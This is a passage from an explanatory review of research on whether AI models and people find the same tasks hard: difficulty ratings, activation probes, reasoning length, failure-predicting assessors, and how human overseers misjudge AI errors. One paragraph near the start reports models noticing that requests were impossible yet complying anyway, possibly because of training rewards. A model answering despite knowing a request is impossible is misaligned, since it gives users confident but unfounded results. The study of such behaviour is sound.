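Results from 2026 partly support the first prediction. GPT-6 Astra did better than people on *FlowBench*'s distance questions, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within six months. But GPT-5.5 did badly on the visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers*, which people found easy, and mazes were still the hardest puzzles for the models Wang and colleagues tested.

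On gaps in the training data, Mosolova and Seddah found that models with more than 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) generally knew more than smaller ones but still did worse on popular culture than on history. They did not test any of the leading commercial models, which may know far more and can often search the web.

The effect of tokens is harder to judge. In Hardy's analysis, larger models agreed with human raters only modestly more than smaller ones did. A reasoning model can also write a word out letter by letter before answering, which would reduce the problem without changing the tokeniser.

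Misleading cues seem to affect some companies' newer models less. The share of impossible requests that models noticed and refused rose from 44.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 54.8% with Opus 4.7, and from 41.2% with GPT-5.4 to 45.5% with GPT-5.5. At DeepSeek, the share fell from 23.8% with R1, an older reasoning model, to 14.4% with the newer V4-Pro. Training rewards may explain part of that drop, because V4-Pro noticed the problem but complied anyway on 33.2% of questions, compared with 16.1% for R1.

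## How well models judge difficulty

A model might be able to predict what people will find hard even if it finds different things hard itself, just as teachers can predict which exercises their pupils will fail even though they can solve them all. But judging difficulty can mean predicting either people's mistakes or the model's own, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

### Rating exam questions for students

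Li and colleagues gave 21 models exam questions with the right answers and asked how hard students would find the questions. They compared the ratings with difficulty data from real students on four exams. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Exam | Questions | Correlation, average model | Correlation, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 (GPT-5) |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 (GPT-4.1) |
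| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 (Qwen2.5-32B) |

Models that did better on the exams weren't reliably better at rating their difficulty. GPT-5 averaged 0.34 across the four exams, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44. Ratings also clustered towards the easy end of the scale, so models, especially strong ones, underestimated how hard students would find the exams.

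The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results. This limits the benefit of averaging, which removes the errors that models make independently but not the ones they share. On SAT mathematics, averaging the ratings of the 14 best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, and adding weaker models lowered it again. On the medical questions, adding just a few other models to the best one made the result worse.

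The models' pooled errors correlate with student difficulty (0.13 on the medical questions and 0.39 on SAT mathematics, for example) almost exactly as well as the average model's ratings do. Li and colleagues conclude that the errors match student difficulty even less well than the ratings do, but this is true only of the better raters.

They also tried asking each model to answer as a weak student. If a model could imitate one, its errors on the exam would show which questions are hard. But the instruction usually changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. GPT-5's score on the medical questions went from 94.6% to 93.9%, and GPT-4o's rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. The largest drop for any model on any exam was 5.5 points. The prompts didn't describe what a weak student gets wrong or give examples of real student errors, so more detailed instructions might work better.

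The study doesn't compare the models with teachers, so it doesn't show whether an experienced person would do better than the average correlation of 0.28 across all models and exams.

### Rating questions the model itself will fail

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a difficulty rating picks out failures. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher rating than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half.

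Suppose a model fails two questions that it rated 7 and 4, and solves three that it rated 5, 3 and 2. Pairing each failure with each success gives six pairs. The failure has the higher rating in five of them (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The numbers between 0.5 and 1 are hard to interpret on their own, so the table converts them into the share of errors that someone would find by checking the 20% of answers with the highest ratings. The conversion assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, and that the ratings of right and wrong answers are each normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

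| AUROC | Errors found by checking the top fifth |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 20% |
| 0.56 | 26% |
| 0.67 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.84 | 65% |

The average of 0.56 in Li and colleagues' study is therefore only slightly better than checking at random. Only three of the 21 models averaged above 0.60. GPT-5 did best, scoring 0.73 on the Cambridge questions and 0.72 on SAT reading, but only 0.60 on the medical and mathematics questions. Even its good scores are imprecise. It answered 97.6% of the SAT reading questions correctly, and with only about 32 errors, the 95% interval around the 0.72 runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.82.

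Those models were rating questions for students and could see the answers, so they might have done better at a fairer test of self-knowledge. Akimitsu (2026) ran something closer to such a test in *Wrong and More Confident*. He gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems. In separate conversations, he asked them to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They didn't see the answers, and he didn't ask them to think about students.

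The ratings correlated with accuracy at −0.185, so they explained about 3% of its variation. Most of the relation came from the problems rated hardest:

| Model's own rating | Share answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 66.6% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38.1% |

These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.60, close to what Li and colleagues found with a quite different set-up. Some of the weakness may come from pooling models. If a strong model gives scores around 8 and a weak one gives scores around 3, combining them would weaken the overall relation even if each ranked its own problems well. But pooling is unlikely to explain all of the weakness, because the results are flat over the lower half of the scale.

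Akimitsu also added to each problem a passage that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, but the models rated the altered problems about 0.18 points easier. That difference could be chance (p = 0.071). Still, if the models had recognised the passage as an obstacle, they should have rated the problems harder.

He argues that red herrings reduce accuracy most on problems a model rates as easy. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the problems rated easiest and 6.1 on those rated hardest. However, the models never solved 42.3% of the hardest-rated problems even without the red herring, so accuracy on those couldn't fall any further. When he left out problems that a model solved less than a fifth of the time, the relation between difficulty rating and lost accuracy was no longer statistically significant.

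Neither study asked a model to rate its confidence in its own answer, and a model that rates difficulty poorly may still be better at rating its confidence.

### Reading difficulty from a model's activations

Researchers can also look for difficulty inside a model without asking it anything. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to predict some property of a question from the numbers a model computes while processing it. It works like this:

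1. Give the model a question and stop before it writes anything. At each layer, the model has by then computed a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations, and there may be thousands of them in each list.
2. Record the list at one layer for one of the last tokens in the prompt, where the model has already processed the whole question.
3. Repeat this for several hundred questions of known difficulty, and find the weights that bring a weighted sum of the activations as close as possible to the known values.
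4. Apply the same weights to new questions, and compare the predictions with the real difficulty.

With activations h and weights w, the formula is

predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The model doesn't change. The formula is deliberately simple, because a more powerful one might compute the difficulty on its own instead of reading it from the activations.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted such probes to 60 models. On problems with difficulty scores based on human results, the highest correlation between a probe's predictions and difficulty was 0.88 for the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and 0.81 for programming contests. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose difficulty scores come from language models' success rates, the highest correlation was only 0.58.

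Model size mattered little for the contest mathematics. Probes on models with half a billion parameters reached 0.82 to 0.84, although models that small presumably can't solve many of the problems. A model's activations can evidently indicate how hard people find a problem even when the model can't solve it.

They then followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through reinforcement learning, in which it was rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Probes could read human difficulty from its activations as well as before, or better. The probes became worse at reading the difficulty scores derived from language models, and lost up to half of their accuracy in some layers.

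Lugoloobi and Russell take this to mean that training strengthens a human-like sense of difficulty and overwrites the machine-derived one. A simpler explanation is that the GSM8K scores reflect what a fixed set of other models got wrong, which became less relevant to the trained model as it improved. The result also comes from a single training run, because they lacked the resources to save checkpoints from more.

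The researchers have some evidence that the difficulty signal affects the model's output, as well as being something that can be read from its activations. When they pushed the same model's activations in the "easy" direction while it worked, it wrote less and solved more problems at every level of difficulty. It is unclear why this helps. In one example, the unaltered model repeated a single word until it ran out of space, and the push stopped the repetition.

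### Predicting success before the answer

The figures of 0.88 and 0.58 are for different questions as well as different kinds of difficulty. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, avoided this problem by measuring both kinds of difficulty on the same AMC questions. They had each model answer every question repeatedly, then trained one probe to predict human difficulty and another to predict that model's success rate. Both probes used the model's activations from before it began to answer.

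For comparison, they fitted a formula that could see only which words a question contained:

| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words only | Own success: probe | Own success: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

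How hard a problem is for people is easier to read from every one of these models than how likely the model is to solve it. But much of the result for human difficulty comes from the problem's wording alone, because problems about certain topics tend to be hard, and a list of the words in a problem is enough to identify its topic.

The probe for success got worse as the model reasoned more. On a wider set of mathematics questions, where the model gave five answers and the most common one counted, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. Lugoloobi and colleagues think that longer reasoning changes how the model represents its chance of success. The probe also predicts success before the reasoning starts, so its predictions could plausibly get worse when more of the outcome depends on the reasoning.

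Measurement noise probably contributes too. The estimates of GPT-OSS-20B's success rates come from only five attempts per question. When the model gets most questions right every time, much of the remaining variation is luck, which no probe could predict.

A more flexible, non-linear probe recovered most of the lost AUROC (0.76 at high reasoning), which suggests the information was still there but harder to extract. However, the same type of probe fell to a correlation of 0.11 on the AMC success rates, so the evidence is mixed.

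Even at high reasoning, the success probe predicted the model's failures on the AMC questions better than human difficulty did. This comparison is the most relevant to an overseer, who would otherwise go by what people find hard. The researchers also used the predictions to choose between models. They sent each question to whichever of five options offered the best trade-off between predicted success and cost, and matched the accuracy of the most accurate option on one mathematics benchmark at about 70% lower cost.

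The researchers didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give to chatbot users.

### Why a model doesn't say what a probe finds

Some of the same models appear in both kinds of study, and the probes do far better than the models' own ratings.

| Model | Stated ratings, SAT mathematics | Probe, AMC problems |
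|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.85 |

These results are compatible because a model can't necessarily report everything its activations contain. Its output depends on what training taught it to do with them. Training to predict text and solve problems rewards a model for using signs of difficulty, for instance to adjust how long it works, but rarely for rating difficulty accurately on a scale from 1 to 10.

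*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same point about another task, finding the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. If a model answers a direct question poorly, the information may be missing, or it may be present in the activations but not reach the output, so the study uses probes as well as prompts.

The comparison also favours the probes, because researchers fit them to hundreds of questions with known difficulty, which teaches them which patterns matter and what the scale means. Li and colleagues' models had to rate questions without any examples. Training of this kind can produce a high score without any understanding of what students struggle with. The word-only formula, fitted to the same training labels as the probes, reached 0.72 to 0.74, which is higher than any model's stated ratings on any of Li and colleagues'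 exams.

The question sets also differ, so the size of the gap in the table isn't reliable. A better test would ask a model to rate the same problems as the probe, after showing it a few hundred rated examples. If its ratings then matched the probe's, the problem would mostly be learning the scale. If they didn't, that would be much stronger evidence that models can't report what their activations contain.

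The same distinction applies to predicting a model's own failures. Stated ratings give an AUROC of around 0.56 to 0.60, while probes predicting GPT-OSS-20B's success on mathematics gave 0.64 to 0.78. But the activations contain a weaker signal here, so better reporting could bring only limited improvement.

### Reasoning length and human response time

How much a reasoning model writes also gives some indication of how difficult a problem is. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) found that the length of a model's reasoning predicts how long people take, both between items of the same task and between kinds of task.

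Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across seven tasks. They repeated the comparison with two GPT-OSS models on six of the tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgements about causes. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 within tasks and were about 0.89 across tasks.

The correlations across tasks are imprecise because each task supplies only one data point. With six points, the 95% interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.28 to 0.99. The correlations also depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. Arithmetic was the least demanding of Hu and Wang's tasks for both people and models, but among Wang, Insulla and Montanari's puzzles it took people the longest, and the correlation across all puzzle types was negative. Within each type, the correlation was about as high as in de Varda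 and colleagues' study, so the match within a task seems to be the more reliable finding.

Critics have suggested that the match might reflect wordiness, since reasoning models write long passages even about 2 + 2. Hu and Wang tested this by comparing easier and harder versions of sums, such as adding two numbers or three, or adding without or with carrying. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down when the sums were written in digits but had no clear effect when they were in words. The larger model showed the same pattern, which a fixed habit of wordiness wouldn't easily produce.

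Hu and Wang's other main result is weaker. They report that the match with people stayed the same whether the models' reasoning effort was low, medium or high. But on arithmetic the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, so there was little reason for the match to change. Their statistical tests for a difference were also inconclusive.

None of this shows that people and models solve the problems in the same way. De Varda and colleagues have replied to critics that they claim a similarity in what problems demand, not in the steps taken to solve them. Even the similarity in effort may be limited. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, argues that a correlation across items can hide opposite strategies. People and models both respond to difficulty, but when Wang compares responses to the same item, people tend to give up where models keep going.

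A match between reasoning length and human response time doesn't mean that long reasoning is a good sign of an error. Models write more on questions that people find hard, as Park and colleagues also found on the Korean exam. Lugoloobi and colleagues saw this even on problems well within the model's ability, and conclude that length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's risk of failing. Their results don't fully support ruling out a link with that risk, because success also fell as length rose. Length is probably related to the risk of failure, but a supervisor who treats every long answer as doubtful will spend a lot of time on hard problems that the model got right.

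### Predictors built from outside

Researchers can also train a second program, called an assessor, on a record of which questions a model passed and failed, and use it to predict the result on a new question. The assessor doesn't need the model's ratings or reasoning, or access to internals such as its activations.

The obvious way to build a predictor of whether a model will answer a question correctly is to train a language model on the text of past questions and whether each answer was right. But the predictor may learn quirks of its training questions and fail on different ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by describing each question in terms of the abilities it demands. Its collection of questions is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

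It has 18 scales, most running from 0 for no demand to "5+". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to get the answer by guessing. A language model rates questions using written rubrics that define each level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out might get 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

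Researchers can place a model on the same scales. Its ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like METR's time horizon. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is well below the question's demand. Unlike a single scale, a set of scales can represent two solvers who find different things hard, since each may be strong on different scales.

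To make the predictions, the researchers trained a standard statistical classifier on the 19 numbers. They used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and the results of 15 language models, the most accurate of which was OpenAI's o1. They compared this classifier with a fine-tuned version of the language model LLaMA and with a classifier that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the words in the question. The table gives the AUROC, averaged with more weight on the more accurate models.

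| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor told successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model, but its probabilities were better calibrated, with an average error of about 1 percentage point instead of 4. It also trained in 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On benchmarks that the assessors had never seen, the demand-based assessor was also better at picking out failures. The predictor based on word embeddings failed on these benchmarks. For several strong models its AUROC was around 0.4, so it tended to rate their failures as safer than their successes.

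The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models. For o1, the AUROC of the demand-based assessor fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to training data that covers too few combinations of demands and has too few questions hard enough to make strong models fail. Another possible reason is that each benchmark has its own typical profile of demands, so an assessor can succeed partly by working out which of its training benchmarks a question belongs to. This doesn't help on a new benchmark.

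Questions like the car-wash riddle could be a particular problem for this approach. The riddle needs little knowledge or calculation, so an assessor would probably predict success unless the scale for identifying relevant information reflected the distracting distance. ADeLe's scales are best suited to predicting failures on questions that are beyond a model's abilities, and these probably make up a smaller share of a more capable model's failures.

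*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the demand levels to train assessors that estimate, before a model answers, the risk that it will fail. It also uses the levels to examine when different warning signals work.

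## How people predict where an AI will fail

An assessor learns from thousands of a model's results, but people who check a model's work usually have only a handful, along with their own sense of which tasks are hard. Assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for the AI is called human projection. It affects both what people expect before they see a model work and how much they conclude from each success or failure.

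### What one failure implies

Suppose an observer thinks a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong solver gets 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak solver gets 60% and 20% right. The observer then sees the solver fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new odds:

odds of "strong" after = odds before × (strong solver's failure rate / weak solver's failure rate)

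The odds that the solver is strong rather than weak start at 1. If it failed an easy item, the failure rates are 5% for strong solvers and 40% for weak ones, so the odds fall to 1/8, a probability of 11%. If it failed a hard item, the rates are 40% and 80%, so the odds fall to 1/2, a probability of 33%. Failing an easy item lowers the probability more because strong solvers rarely do it.

If how hard people find an item has no effect on a solver's chance of getting it right, a strong solver might get 80% of all items right and a weak one 40%. Starting from even odds that the solver is strong, a failure on any item lowers those odds to 20/60, a probability of 25%.

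| What the observer sees | Chance of "strong" if success depends on human difficulty | Chance of "strong" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy item | 11% | 25% |
| Failure on a hard item | 33% | 25% |
| Success on an easy item | 61% | 67% |
| Success on a hard item | 75% | 67% |

Projection means judging an AI by what people find hard, even though AI models find different things hard. People who do this give up on an AI too quickly after it fails a task that is easy for people, and are too impressed when it solves one that people find hard.

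The observer also mispredicts single items. After seeing the solver fail one easy item, an observer who projects expects it to get 64% of easy items and 24% of hard ones right, when the correct figure is 50% for both. If this observer can check only some of the answers, they will concentrate on the hard items, although answers to the easy ones are just as likely to be wrong.

### Predicting ChatGPT's results in school mathematics

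Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, allow for people who project only partly. In their model, a person's estimate of how hard a task is for the AI is a weighted average:

estimated AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

With λ at 1, the person projects fully, and with λ at 0, not at all. They also assume that a failure on an easier task is stronger evidence of low ability, as in the example above. (The paper prints its formal condition for failures with the inequality the wrong way round, but its predictions need the version used here.)

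They tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 with 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools. They measured each question's human difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong, based on about 40 answers per question. ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for people, and failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty. Its success rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in human difficulty, with a standard error about as large, so the data are consistent with either no relation or a mild one.

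Next, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant attempted ten problems and stated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered each one correctly. Participants earned small payments for accuracy. Neither group knew about the other.

| | Chance given to ChatGPT | Chance given to a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest questions | About 90% | About 85% |
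| Hardest questions | About 65% | About 30% |
| Average | 80% | 64% |

People's average prediction of ChatGPT's performance was almost exactly right, but they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

As mathematics problems got harder, people's expectations fell only about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person, which could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto AI. However, among those predicting a person's results, the expectations of the most optimistic tenth fell almost as gently as those for ChatGPT. The gentler slope for ChatGPT may therefore come largely from a belief that machines are good at mathematics, rather than from weaker projection.

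The researchers also measured how people learn from a single result. Participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on one hard question, saw how it had done on a different question, then revised their prediction. The researchers estimate that a failure on a question that 9% of people get wrong lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on one that 77% get wrong. The effect was larger for successes. Solving a question that 87% of people get wrong raised expectations by about 13 points more than solving one that 7% get wrong.

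### Sixty chances to learn

People might drop a mistaken assumption once they have seen enough results. To find out, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants assign 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and showed them whether each choice succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard, with a human success rate of 23%. The researchers had set up the problems so that the AI solved 66% of each kind. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. These are the expected results of the four possible choices:

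| Final choice | Expected successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI can never settle on the best choice of which problems to give it. If the AI beats people on hard problems, this person concludes that it has more ability and so should beat people on easy problems too, and gives it all of them.

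Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others read a neutral description of it as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% divided the work correctly, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group. This suggests that a human-like presentation encourages people to judge an AI as they would judge a person. But most of the Morgan group still divided the work correctly, so they can't have judged the AI entirely as they would a person.

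Luck could also account for some of the over-adoption. If a participant gave 15 of the easy problems to people and 15 to the AI, the AI would do better by chance about one time in six, which is close to the 15% in the black-box group. Luck can't easily explain why the figure was more than twice as high with Morgan, because the researchers assigned the presentations at random.

The improvement in choices is less certain than the drop in over-adoption. In a first sample of 309 people, the black-box presentation also reduced over-adoption but didn't lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they told a second sample that one kind of problem was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. The figures above come from that second sample. The presentations also differed in name, logo and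 wording, so it is unclear which of these mattered most.

### Strange mistakes from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey summarised parenting books and articles into questions and answers, which the site's staff checked. It matches each new question to one of these questions. When it makes a mistake, it gives a sound answer to a different question.

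Some of these mistakes are easier to understand than others. For example, when a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain whether to put the seat in the front or the back, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. It is much easier to imagine a person making the first mistake. The researchers had other parents rate real conversations and found five pairs in which the answers were equally useless but one misunderstanding was more reasonable than the other.

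Next, 905 current or expecting parents saw three good answers from the chatbot, Dewey, followed by two bad ones. The bad answers were both reasonable mistakes for some parents and both unreasonable for the rest. Both kinds of mistake lowered parents' estimates of how often Dewey was right, but the drop was 80% larger after unreasonable mistakes. When parents could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of articles, 39% chose Dewey after unreasonable mistakes and 49% did after reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who saw unreasonable mistakes used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of those who saw reasonable ones. These are only about six and 15 people, so the choice of link is stronger evidence.

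This experiment concerns how closely an answer resembles the right one, not how hard the question is. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that participants overreacted, since the chatbot, Dewey, usually gives useful answers. That supports the view that people lowered their opinion of Dewey too much, but they may still be able to learn more about a system from a strange mistake than from an ordinary one.

Whether projection misleads people depends on the AI. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and the paper doesn't present its results as a guide to newer models. On the Korean entrance exam, newer models did somewhat worse on questions that more students failed, so people would be partly right to expect a decline. But a prediction of 65% correct on the hardest questions would be far too low for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which made almost no errors on that exam.

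The evidence about people's expectations should stay relevant longer than the evidence about ChatGPT, because participants made their first predictions before seeing any of its answers to the test questions. But they made those predictions in December 2023, and people have since had much more experience with chatbots. Dreyfuss and Raux avoid calling projection an error. Assuming that a system resembles a person may be a sensible start for someone who knows little about it, since learning about each kind of task separately takes longer.

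### From one answer to the next

To judge a model by one answer, people must also decide which other questions that answer is relevant to. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of such judgements for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

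For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where people would, and collected more of those. The resulting collection is useful for studying when people generalise, but a poor guide to how often they do. BERT achieved an AUROC of 0.81 at predicting which pairs would change people's estimates, compared with 0.60 for a formula based only on whether the earlier answer was right.

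BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more to errors than to correct answers. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance that people would change their expectations was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour affected expectations about a complex chemistry question more than a correct answer did, which had little effect. Projection would produce this pattern, although Vafa and colleagues warn that such patterns don't always hold.

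They also point out that a more capable model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve multivariable problems, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 questions on each of the three subjects. It gets only two thirds of them right, although it can answer every question the first model can.

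There is less evidence that this happens with real models. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate people's beliefs about eight models and compared these beliefs with the models' answers. The beliefs fitted GPT-4 best when wrongly trusting a model counted the same as wrongly doubting it, but worst when wrongly trusting it counted 99 times as much. In the second case, the fit scored 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model.

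With the 99-to-1 weighting, the score is close to the average doubt people had about the questions a model went on to fail. People would therefore have given each of the eight models a little over a 60% chance of success on the questions it failed. This overconfidence is a bigger concern for oversight than the small gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca.

### Expecting an AI to be good at everything

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied whether people see an AI as having one general ability or several separate ones. They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. For the AIs, the researchers chose early language models that were about as accurate as the people.

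Participants who never saw any results expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the true scores after each set adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. Even after all 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

The researchers fitted the item response formula to these estimates, using perceived ability and difficulty in place of the real values. A version with a separate ability for each topic predicted the estimates better than one with a single ability, so participants noticed that the AI had strengths and weaknesses. But they expected its abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. After 16 sets, their estimates for each topic were still too close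 to the AI's overall average. An overseer who makes this mistake will trust a model too much on its weakest topics.

One of the study's results suggests that participants didn't simply project their own sense of difficulty onto the AI. When they made predictions about another person, the best-fitting model was one in which they used their own sense of which questions were hard and adjusted only for ability. When they made predictions about an AI, a model in which they judged difficulty separately fitted slightly better. This is consistent with the gentler slope in Dreyfuss and Raux's data, although that slope was still clear.

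People may also overestimate how much an AI helps with easy work. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI help to save 68.5 seconds per task on average. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no measurable difference on easy ones.

### Watching a spaceship land

Even someone watching an AI at work may not be able to predict when it will fail. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, had 119 students play 30 rounds of a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The students then watched the first half to three quarters of each recorded landing, some flown by a person and others by an AI, and predicted whether it would succeed.

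The researchers had adjusted the game so that the AI and people succeeded about equally often, but the AI flew differently from people. People usually tried to steady the ship above the target and then descend, while the AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide the ship in between them.

| Landings | Correct predictions, AI | Correct predictions, person |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 61.6% | 69.8% |
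| Failed | 54.2% | 65.9% |

These are the results when students knew who was flying. The gap was similar when they didn't, so it seems to come from how the AI flies and not from the label. The 54.2% is the most worrying figure for an overseer who might need to step in, because random guessing would catch half the failures.

The students also believed they had predicted the AI as well as the person. They got no feedback between landings, so they had no chance to notice the difference or learn the AI's style. The study suggests that knowing how a person would do a task is less useful when the AI does it another way. It doesn't test projection directly, because it didn't vary how hard a landing was for people.

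### Mistakes on easy diagrams

If people assume that an AI finds the same things hard as they do, they should lose more trust in it when it fails at something easy than when it fails at something hard. An earlier study by Papenmeier and others found a similar effect, with people judging a predictive model less accurate when its errors fell on tasks described as easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also rely less on an AI after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones, and found no clear difference.

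In one experiment, 577 adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, participants' best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

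Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. They were $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones. The unrounded difference was about one cent and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.161).

This doesn't necessarily contradict Dreyfuss and Raux. In their experiment, an easy failure lowered the expected chance of success by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. If people bid the expected value of a $0.50 reward, an easy failure would lower their bids by about 2.5 cents more than a hard one. The 95% interval in the diagram study runs from roughly −1 to 3 cents, so it includes an effect of that size. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of about 5 cents.

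Bids also seem to be an insensitive measure of what people believe. When the tool made five errors in ten in the demonstration instead of one, its success rate was 40 percentage points lower. That should lower the value of using it by 20 cents, but bids fell by only six cents.

Other results from the same study do show some effect of whether the AI's errors were on easy or hard diagrams. Participants rated how useful they expect AI to be before and after the experiment, and errors on easy diagrams had a worse effect on these ratings than errors on hard ones (p = 0.036, one-sided test). Participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

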